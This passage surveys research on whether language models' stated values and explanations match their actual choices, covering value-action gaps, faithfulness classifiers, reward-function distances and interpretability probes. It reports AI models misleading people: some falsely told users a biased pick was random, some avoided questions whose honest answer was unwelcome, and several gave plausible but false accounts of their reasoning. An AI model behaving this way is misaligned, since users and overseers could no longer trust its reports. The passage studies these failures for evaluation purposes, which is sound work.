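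In Shen and colleagues' results, statement and action disagreed in only 14–19% of the combinations. The reported F1 scores, from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, make the gap look much larger because they count only *rejected* values as hits. The models accepted most values, so a modest number of mismatches outweighs the few hits. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and note that random answers would score about 0.3. If accepted values count as the hits instead, the published counts imply scores of about 0.89 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini, and the difference between the models nearly disappears.

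Comparing the match rate with chance is more informative than either version. The same counts imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the action expressing the value about 97% of the time overall, and about 90% of the time even for values it had said it rejected. At these rates, its statements and choices would match 78% of the time even if they were unrelated, and they actually matched 81% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures are 71% and 85%. GPT-4o-mini's statements therefore help predict its choices, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's help very little.

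The actions add some error. When 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% correct, so faulty actions could account for a good part of the mismatches. Even a correct action may be a poor test of the value. In one mismatch, a model said it disagreed with "social power" at work in India, then chose an action in which a person makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Most managers do these things, whether or not they want to dominate anyone.

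### Letting the model decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studies neutrality, which was a nuisance for Gu and colleagues when Claude gave neutral answers. The study tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models chose between actions in 3,000 concrete dilemmas from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), where each action favours some values over others. A value's rating rose when the model chose an action that served it and fell when the model chose against it, much as a chess player's rating changes after a game.

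Mahajan and colleagues varied whether the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends":

| General questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

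They discarded neutral answers before ranking the values. In the general questions, this removed comparisons where the model had no firm view and would otherwise have had to pick almost arbitrarily. Between 48% and 100% of answers to these questions were neutral, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, many models stayed neutral so often that few choices were left. A model that is neutral in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves 60 choices for ranking 16 values, so the resulting order is mostly noise.

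Llama 3.1 405B faced the same dilemmas under the same rules in both rows. Only the format of the general questions changed, so the higher score in the second row does not mean that the model became more truthful. The higher score measures only whether the priorities that a model commits to show up in its choices. More capable models did better on this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and score across 16 models. When the models had to choose in both parts, the correlation was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

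Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This reminder rarely helped, and the Claude models' scores consistently fell. It should have helped if the models had been trying to follow their rankings but applying them carelessly. The rankings seem to have been answers to abstract questions rather than rules the models use to resolve dilemmas.

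### Stating a trade-off in numbers

A ranking of values doesn't show how much of one value an agent would give up for another. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models about such trade-offs directly. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked each model to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked how probable the disease was, and how bad a missed disease or a deferral would be compared with a false alarm.

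The models' stated costs, combined with their own probabilities, predicted 24–60% of their decisions, while costs that the researchers fitted to those decisions reproduced 61–82%. The fitted costs had an advantage because they were tested on the same decisions they were fitted to. But the fit had only two free cost ratios, which leaves little room for overfitting, and the gap was large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, where stated costs predicted 24% of decisions and fitted costs reproduced 82%. All the models overstated how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm.

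Even so, the models may not have had one fixed set of costs to report. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the patient's description, the models deferred less, and the costs that best explained their decisions changed substantially. An accurate report of the costs under one version of the prompt would therefore have been wrong under the other.

### Why an honest agent can score low

An agent with weak preferences will give unstable answers to both kinds of question, so the two resulting rankings can't agree closely. As a rough guide, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of each ranking's correlation with a repeat of itself. If the purchasing agent's stated ranking correlates at 0.6 with the one it gives on another day, and its choices are equally unstable, even a perfectly accurate account would correlate with its choices at only about 0.6. If a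 survey reports 0.5 without this ceiling, readers can't tell whether the result is nearly perfect or mediocre.

Weak preferences are also a problem when a survey allows only one answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options with four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and name the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but its most influential attribute matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. If safety and efficacy matter almost equally, naming the wrong one is a small mistake, yet it counts as much as naming an irrelevant attribute. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, the thickness of the label's border, models named it in only about 0.2% of answers.

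General principles also allow exceptions. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, one model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, then chose to criticise its religious group publicly when it disagreed with the group. Many people who sincerely value loyalty would do the same. A researcher can tell an exception from a false statement by asking the agent about the case in advance. If GPT-4.1 had said beforehand that it would not sacrifice two people for five, its refusal to swerve would have confirmed its account. If an agent can describe its exceptions only after making them, researchers can't use its account to predict its choices.

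A low score can also come from how researchers measure values in the choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's replies, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 replies. When the researchers measured the qualities by features of the text, participants who said they valued a quality did not reward it more. When the researchers instead used other people's impressions of the model that wrote the reply, participants did favour models strong in the qualities they valued. Both analyses used the same statements and ratings, so the choice of measure alone made participants look much less self-aware in the first.

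### Hypothetical choices and real ones

When a model chooses what a self-driving car should do in a story, the choice has no consequences for the model or anyone else. Economists generally class answers to hypothetical questions as stated preferences, even when the answers are choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Gu and colleagues in *AI Revealed Preferences*. It applies equally to the actions in the value-action survey and the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*. In all three studies, a gap shows that a model's statements about principles disagree with its statements about cases, and either could be the worse guide to what the model would do.

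Hypothetical answers can be informative. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* reports that, across 28 models, the priority a model gave to certain values in the dilemmas correlated with how well it resisted harmful requests in a separate test. The correlation for privacy was 0.51. But safety training could have shaped both, so the correlation doesn't show that the priorities produced the resistance.

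Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences models express in hypothetical choices affect the quality of their work. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as different policies or saving lives in different countries. The choices were very consistent, and a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written under an instruction to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could vary the quality of their work and the judges could detect it.

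This result shows that even a very consistent set of hypothetical choices may not predict what a model does on an actual task. It doesn't show that the models misreported their preferences, because a model could prefer one policy and still think it right to write equally well for either, as a professional would.

Wang and colleagues avoided hypothetical choices by making 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. In the others, it chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional tasks to begin. The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments) but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

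The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than for creative ones of the same length. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect is equivalent to choosing such a question about one time in seven when the alternative differs only in this respect. A model that describes itself as willing to tell users hard truths would therefore be leaving out its tendency to avoid these questions. Wang and colleagues did not compare the choices with such descriptions, so their study provides only the choice data for an index of the gap between the two.

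The design comes from experiments in which people receive what they choose, so they have a reason to choose what they want. It is unclear whether a model has anything at stake in which task it does. This is less of a problem for a truthfulness index, because the model's choice of which question to answer affects whoever asked, whether or not it reveals an underlying preference.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) measures both stated motivation and choices. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. In separate conversations, they told the models to pick one of two tasks and do it. The models tended to pick the task they had rated higher, and when they made the same choice twice, the chosen task's rating was on average 12 points higher than the other's.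 The researchers stopped each model after it had chosen, but they had told it to do the task, so the choice was not presented as hypothetical.

The models' motivation ratings before a task also weakly predicted how well they did it. The ratings correlated at 0.33 with the quality score that another language model gave the result, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. Much of this correlation could come from differences between tasks, because the type of task explained 68% of the variation in ratings. For example, counting from one to a billion gets a low rating and a poor result, and both are predictable without knowing anything about motivation. The models also reported high motivation for volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. Their ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about what would motivate a typical human, so the models may partly be repeating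 what people write about work.

When Nahum and colleagues promised models a $1,000 reward, the models reported more motivation but did not reliably perform better. Telling them that effort was pointless lowered both reported motivation and performance. The models' reports were therefore a better guide to which task they would pick than to how well they would do it.

A model's general statement can also be more accurate than its account of a particular choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate leisure activities, then to break a tie between two of them at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models picked the activities they had rated higher more often than chance, and mostly told the user, falsely, that the pick was random.

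## Matching a sentence to an objective

Most of these surveys asked for answers that are easy to score, such as a rating or a choice between two values. But agents usually explain themselves in sentences, so someone has to decide whether a sentence agrees with a set of weights. Pres and colleagues describe this step as a function that takes a model's description of itself and its answers to many inputs, and returns a higher number the more consistent the description is with the answers. Their definition doesn't include a method for calculating the number.

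To match a sentence to an agent's objective, a researcher can compare its wording with a description of the objective, ask a judge model whether the two match, translate the sentence into a reward function and measure its distance from the actual one, or test whether the sentence helps someone predict the agent's new choices. Each method can give a wrong result even when the researcher knows the objective exactly.

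### Comparing the words

The simplest comparator counts the words that two texts share. Suppose the firm describes the purchasing agent's objective as "I choose suppliers for commission, not for quality", and the agent says "I choose suppliers for quality, not for commission". Both sentences contain the same words, so the cosine similarity between their word counts is 1. An honest agent that said "whoever pays me most wins" would score 0. Methods that compare meanings instead of words would probably match the honest statement to the objective, but they often rate opposite statements as similar because they share a subject.

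Searching for key phrases can fail in much the same way. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and checked whether they took the action they had decided on in their reasoning. One program looked for phrases such as "should raise" in the reasoning and kept the last one it found. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its own decision 26.4% of the time. The figure was 0.7% when Wang instead read the decision from a labelled line that the model had to write. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. The program had often picked up an action that the model was only considering, and it found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

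A match between decision and action doesn't show that the reasons were true. The purchasing agent could write "Decision: Alder", buy from Alder and still be wrong about why. Wang therefore also checked whether Haiku's decisions followed from its reasons. In a separate run, the model had to write down its estimated chance of winning and the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call). It also had to write a rule to fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

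Haiku's decisions often differed from the ones this rule gives when the chance of winning comes from a simulation. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. About 38% came from a poor estimate of the chance of winning, and 29% were close calls. In the remaining 33%, or 218 decisions, the model broke the rule it had just written. In one case it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

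Of the 218 violations, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule. Some of this imbalance may come from the rule itself, since raising is the boldest action and a player who breaks a rule that implies raising can only be too cautious. But hedging seems to explain part of the imbalance, because violations fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions when Haiku was prompted to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about the hand. The pattern also varies between models. Only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors broke the rule.

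The prompt dictated the rule, so Haiku may never have adopted it. Its remark about marginal strength may better describe why it called. An index would count this explanation as false if it scored only the line with the rule, but might count it as true if it scored the remark. Researchers therefore have to say which part of an explanation they are scoring.

### Asking a judge model

A judge model can handle paraphrases and negations, which a word count can't. Researchers often ask it whether one text implies the other, but the answer doesn't reflect how much weight the objective gives each factor. A weight of 0.6 on commission implies that "commission plays a part in my choices", and so does a weight of 0.01. The purchasing agent could therefore pass this test by mentioning commission as one consideration among many.

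The wording of the question also matters. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from the earlier hint experiments, in which models had switched to the hinted answer:

| Classifier | How it decides | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
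| Phrase search and panel | Three language models vote on traces where the search finds nothing | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The panel and Sonnet gave similar rates for the hint about the automatic grader (80.6% and 77.7%) but very different rates for the professor's opinion (97.3% and 53.9%). In a typical disputed trace, the model writes that the professor suggested B and then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't because the trace presents the professor's view as incidental.

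Young considers both readings defensible. I think Sonnet's question is the better one for a truthfulness index. These models changed their answers after seeing the hint, so if a trace attributes the answer to independent analysis, that reason is probably wrong, even if the trace mentions the professor. But Sonnet can be too generous. When a trace described D as the answer most consistent with "the expected format", Sonnet counted this as a reference to the data tags that listed D.

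Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. For the professor's hint, Young gives these counts:

| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Panel method: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
| Panel method: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the observed agreement. The classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 of the 2,034 traces, or 0.565.
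2. Find how often each classifier says yes. The panel method does so in 1,978 traces (0.972) and Sonnet in 1,097 (0.539).
3. Find the agreement expected if the two were unrelated. Both would say yes in 0.972 × 0.539 = 0.524 of traces and no in 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.013, which adds up to 0.537.
4. Divide the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be: (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the grader's hint, kappa was 0.42.

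The two classifiers had a kappa of only 0.06, but they disagreed almost entirely about how strict to be. The panel method rejected only 2 of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted, when chance alone would lead it to reject about 30. Given how often each classifier accepts a trace, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064. Researchers should publish the counts as well as kappa, because kappa alone does not show whether classifiers differ mainly in strictness.

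### Turning the sentence into a reward function

Translating the agent's reason into numbers lets researchers score how much each attribute matters. But the translator has to choose exact numbers that the sentence doesn't specify. "Quality comes first, with price close behind" could mean weights of 0.55 and 0.45, or 0.6 and 0.4. Some reasons don't translate into weights at all. For example, "We never buy from a supplier that has missed a delivery" describes a limit that applies however large the discount.

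Even when both reward functions are known, subtracting one from the other can mislead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying every reward by a large number can produce a function very far from the original without changing what the agent prefers. Conversely, a reward function whose values are all tiny is very close to its own negative, although the two rank every course of action in opposite orders.

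Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It first adjusts each reward R(s, a, s′), the reward for moving from situation s to s′ by action a, by adding the average of

β × R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − β × R(S, A, S′)

over randomly drawn actions A and situations S and S′. This cancels reward shaping, which changes individual rewards but not the best behaviour.

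Take the purchasing agent's shaping bonus for contracts, with β = 0.9. The agent gets 0.9 for signing a contract and nothing for staying without one, an average of 0.45. Once it has a contract, it loses 0.1 for continuing or 1 for ending it, an average of −0.55. The overall average is −0.05. The adjusted reward for signing is therefore

0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.55) − 0.45 − 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0

The rewards for staying without a contract, continuing one and ending one also become zero, so the bonus has no effect on the distance.

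EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of moves, and converts it into a distance of √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation, so EPIC ignores these changes as well as shaping.

If each purchase stands alone, shaping plays no part and only the correlation matters. The firm can calculate the rewards that the agent's operative and stated weights give to a range of suppliers and correlate them. If each attribute varies by the same amount, and price varies independently of the other two, the result depends on how quality and commission are related:

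| Suppliers in the comparison | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and commission always equal | 1 | 0 |
| Quality and commission unrelated | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| High quality always means low commission | −0.38 | 0.83 |

The middle correlation equals the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights, so irrelevant attributes don't affect it. In the top row, EPIC scores a false account as perfect because every supplier in the comparison is like Alder or Birch.

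Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to expose this weakness. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert player's moves, but 0.40 when measured on a mixture of expert and random moves. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward, so the distance measured on the mixture was the better warning.

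They recommend covering a broad range of realistic situations. However, EPIC's adjustment also uses moves that never happen in practice, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned reward functions can give inaccurate values for those moves. A reward function translated from a sentence has the same problem. "I choose for quality" gives little guidance on what the agent would do if its best supplier went bankrupt, so the translator has to guess.

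STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that standardise each reward function, divide it by its size and then measure how far apart the results are. STARC removes differences in shaping, in scale and in how a reward is spread over outcomes the agent can't control. Suppose one supplier delivers early half the time and another never does. A reward of 1 for each order with the first supplier has the same average as a reward of 2 for each early delivery, so STARC treats the two as identical. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all courses of action in the same order.

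Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small simulated environments and measured how much an agent would lose by pursuing one instead of the other. This loss correlated at 0.856 with a STARC distance and at 0.778 with EPIC.

STARC is better for predicting losses in a known environment, but it can miss a difference that matters for truthfulness. If the first supplier's deliveries became slower, an agent that valued early delivery might leave, while one that simply liked the supplier would stay. Before the change, STARC would rate "I value early delivery" as equally true of both agents because it uses the current odds of early delivery. EPIC doesn't use those odds and can distinguish the agents. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example with two reward functions for crossing a small grid. The functions have an EPIC distance of 0.27 and lead to the same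 route on firm ground, but to different routes if the agent might slip.

Estimates of these distances also need reference points. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance was zero. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the same reward function and its exact opposite. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 could easily conclude that an accurate account was badly wrong.

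### Predicting new choices

The predictive test avoids having to compare a sentence with a set of weights. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. They made one prediction knowing only the original answer and another after also reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

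(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Scores fall short of 1 partly because models answer inconsistently. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 0.36, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 0.78.

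The test can expose a false principle that sounds reasonable. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a self-driving car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Across the models, roughly 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

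However, much of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. Average scores for the five model families fell only from 0.30–0.36 to 0.28–0.33, so a model with no access to the first one's reasoning could provide at least 88% of the gain. The remaining difference was consistent across all five families and is better evidence of self-knowledge than the full score.

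A false explanation can also predict well. If the firm tests the purchasing agent only on suppliers like Alder and Birch, "I choose for quality" will predict its choices as well as the true explanation would.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that predictors may barely use the explanation. They asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label, for example, short biographies by profession. The classifier was wrong in half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Predictors given only the task and the label names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little to the predictors' scores.

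Replacing the professions with names such as "Class_0" should have forced the predictors to rely on the explanations. But the highest-scoring explanation only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and did not describe how the classifier recognised a surgeon. The predictors in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

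Stronger predictors don't always benefit more, though. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They then trained models to explain such behaviour. The explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, which misled strong predictors but still helped weak ones, which had less accuracy to lose. The score therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation, which is a reason to test people too, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did.

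### Reasons that are hard to score

Suppose the purchasing agent says it chose Alder for its "commercial terms". A judge that accepts any more general description would pass this answer, because commission is a commercial term, but it would also have to pass "I chose what seemed best". A judge that insists on the word "commission" would fail an agent that honestly said "what the supplier pays us". This problem of granularity also arises when researchers decide how specifically to describe a goal. The firm can decide how specific the answer must be by asking what it needs to predict. From "what the supplier pays us", but not from "commercial terms", it can predict that the agent may switch to a supplier that doubles its commission.

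An agent may also present a means as an end. If long-term contracts bring in commission every month, the purchasing agent could truthfully say that it looks for long-term contracts. The statement describes its behaviour but not its aim, and will pass the predictive test as long as contracts and commission go together. The firm could test this by offering a long contract without commission alongside a short one with a high commission. If the agent takes the short one, it wanted long contracts for the commission. It would be fair to ask the agent what the contracts are for before marking its answer wrong, since it may have answered a narrower question than the firm meant to ask.

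Many choices have more than one true reason. A judge that has to answer yes or no can't distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one. Two numbers can, as these invented answers from the purchasing agent show:

| Reasons the agent names | Share of named reasons that carry weight | Operative weight they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100% | 0.4 |
| Price and quality | 50% | 0.4 |
| Price, quality and commission | 67% | 1.0 |

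The first answer is true but omits most of what drives the choice. The third is complete, but an agent could also achieve that by listing every attribute it can think of.

Vague reasons are a different problem, because they can fit any choice. "We look for the best overall value" is compatible with buying from either Alder or Birch. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets readers decline to predict, and separately measures how widely an explanation applies to new cases and how often the resulting predictions are right. Without the option to decline, readers would have to guess, and their lucky guesses would count in the explanation's favour.

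### What to publish with a score

The judge's question can change a score a lot, so researchers should publish the comparator's exact prompt, the judge model's name and the part of the explanation it was given. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 94.8% of traces under Young's panel method and 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge.

A score also needs a chance baseline. One way to get it is to pair each explanation with the objective of another agent chosen at random. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the real pairs and 75% of the random ones. The score is then the share of the possible improvement over chance, (0.80 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 0.2. If every agent said "best overall value", the judge would accept real and random pairs equally often and the score would be zero. For the predictive test, a suitable baseline is an explanation written by another model that gave the same answer.

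Researchers should also check the comparator against human labels. Young collected none, so the study can't show which classifier reads the traces as people would. At least two people should label the same sample, because how often they agree shows how clear the question is. The 883 traces that the panel method accepted and Sonnet rejected would be the most useful to label first. People can judge what an explanation claims, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, they can't tell from reading it whether the claim is true. The labelers should therefore judge whether the trace gives the professor's opinion as a reason, not whether the professor influenced the model.

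Finally, researchers should apply several comparators and report the range, as Young recommends. Across the three classifiers, the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B acknowledges hints ranges from 68.3% to 98.9%, and OLMo-3.1-32B's ranges from 66.5% to 81.0%. Qwen's rate is higher under two classifiers and OLMo's under the third, so these results don't establish which model acknowledges hints more often. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate (89.9–97.6%) is well above Seed-1.6-Flash's (26.5–39.7%) under all three.

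## Evidence from inside the model

An agent's stated reasons can match its objective perfectly without being derived from it. For example, the purchasing agent whose engineers trained it to recite its true weights would pass every test that compares its statements with its choices. To find out whether a report is grounded in the agent's objective, researchers have to examine the computation that produced the report.

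A language model passes text through dozens of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next word fragment. Researchers with access to a model can read, remove or replace these numbers.

### Reading, removing and replacing

To read activations, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from them. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the fact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue what models represent, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. They warn that researchers still have to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in activations.

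For example, a probe could probably find each supplier's quality figure in the purchasing agent's activations, because the agent has just read it. But quality doesn't affect the agent's choices. An auditor who took the probe's success as proof that the agent chooses suppliers for their quality would be as wrong as one who believed the agent's explanation.

A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether anything had changed. The models' answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones no better than guessing (0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Yet probes detected the alterations with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model that Ferrara trained for the task correctly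 identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so a model can learn to report this information.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component, by removing it and checking whether the output changes. If the firm ablated the components that represent quality and the agent's choices stayed the same, this would be evidence that the agent doesn't base its choices on quality. It wouldn't be proof, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

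In activation patching, researchers run a model twice under different conditions and copy some activations from one run into the other. Anthropic used a similar method on Claude. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude internally represented Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which showed that it was using its representation of the state to find the capital.

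Patching thousands of components one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all their effects together:

estimated effect of a component = change in its output × how much the answer changes per unit of that change

The second factor is a gradient, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every component. The gradient can vary as a component goes from off to on, so researchers often average it over several steps in between. The result is still an approximation, so careful researchers check it with real interventions.

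### What an agent believes and what it does

Analysts who estimate an agent's objective from its choices usually assume that the agent knew its situation. Suppose the purchasing agent buys from Birch because it mistakenly believes that Birch pays the higher commission. An analyst who knows the true commissions would underestimate how much the agent cares about commission.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate beliefs from values. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move around a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text at every step. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and a version of inverse reinforcement learning that looks one move ahead to estimate how much it valued each situation.

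They then calculated the regret of each move, which is the value the agent loses compared with always knowing its situation and making the best move. Regret has two parts:

- The belief-action gap is the value lost compared with the best single action given the agent's beliefs.
- The value of missing information is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning its true situation before acting.

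Suppose the purchasing agent believes there is a 60% chance that only Alder is paying commission this month and a 40% chance that only Birch is. The commission is worth 10 to it and nothing else differs. Buying from Alder is then worth 6 on average, and buying from Birch is worth 4. If the agent buys from Birch, its belief-action gap is 2. If it knew which supplier was paying, it could get 10 every time, so the missing information is worth another 4, which brings the total regret to 6.

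Okcu and colleagues compared moves that the model made immediately with moves it made after reasoning:

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though the beliefs had become vaguer. The probe identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The model may still have held this information elsewhere, since the probe read only the last three word fragments before the move. When researchers asked the model directly in 15 situations whether the neighbouring cells were blocked, it was right every time, while probes were less reliable.

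The estimated values are a weaker part of the study because they predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap measures how far the moves depart from these values, so a consistent agent can look inconsistent if the values describe its moves badly. Some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore reflect values that fit the moves better rather than better decisions.

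The method doesn't seem to be the only cause of the low accuracy. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, the same method predicted 96.0% of moves when Okcu and colleagues fitted it to an optimal planner's moves, but 45.4% when they fitted it to the agent's. Perhaps no fixed set of values describes this agent well. If so, the agent would have no accurate set of values to report, even if it were honest.

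The researchers also looked at when the model decided. They cut its reasoning traces at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move at each one. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The median point at which its preferred move stopped changing was 49% of the way through the trace.

In 753 of 1,276 decisions, the trace contained a clear conclusion that named the final move. In nearly all of these, the model's preference had settled before that conclusion, by a median of 523 word fragments. Someone reading the trace as a live account would therefore often think the model was still deciding when its preference had already settled. In 63% of decisions, however, the trace had mentioned some possible move before the preference settled.

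The reasoning also affected the choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of a trace from a different decision, it usually preferred the move that trace had led to. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best move always changed the model's preference when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

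Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was (a rank correlation of 0.77), but pushing the activations at the same place towards a chosen move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. This doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information the probe detected, because the probe measured how settled the decision was, while the edit was meant to change which move the model chose. But it does show that finding information at one place in the model is a poor guide to whether editing that place will change the decision.

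### A false account of addition

Looking inside a model can also show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Anthropic traced which internal components had contributed to the answer. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, and the researchers found no step that carried a 1.

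The component for "6 plus 9" was also active when Claude predicted the publication year in a journal citation, because the year depends on the volume number and when the journal began. Replacing it with the component for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Claude was using the memorised rule.

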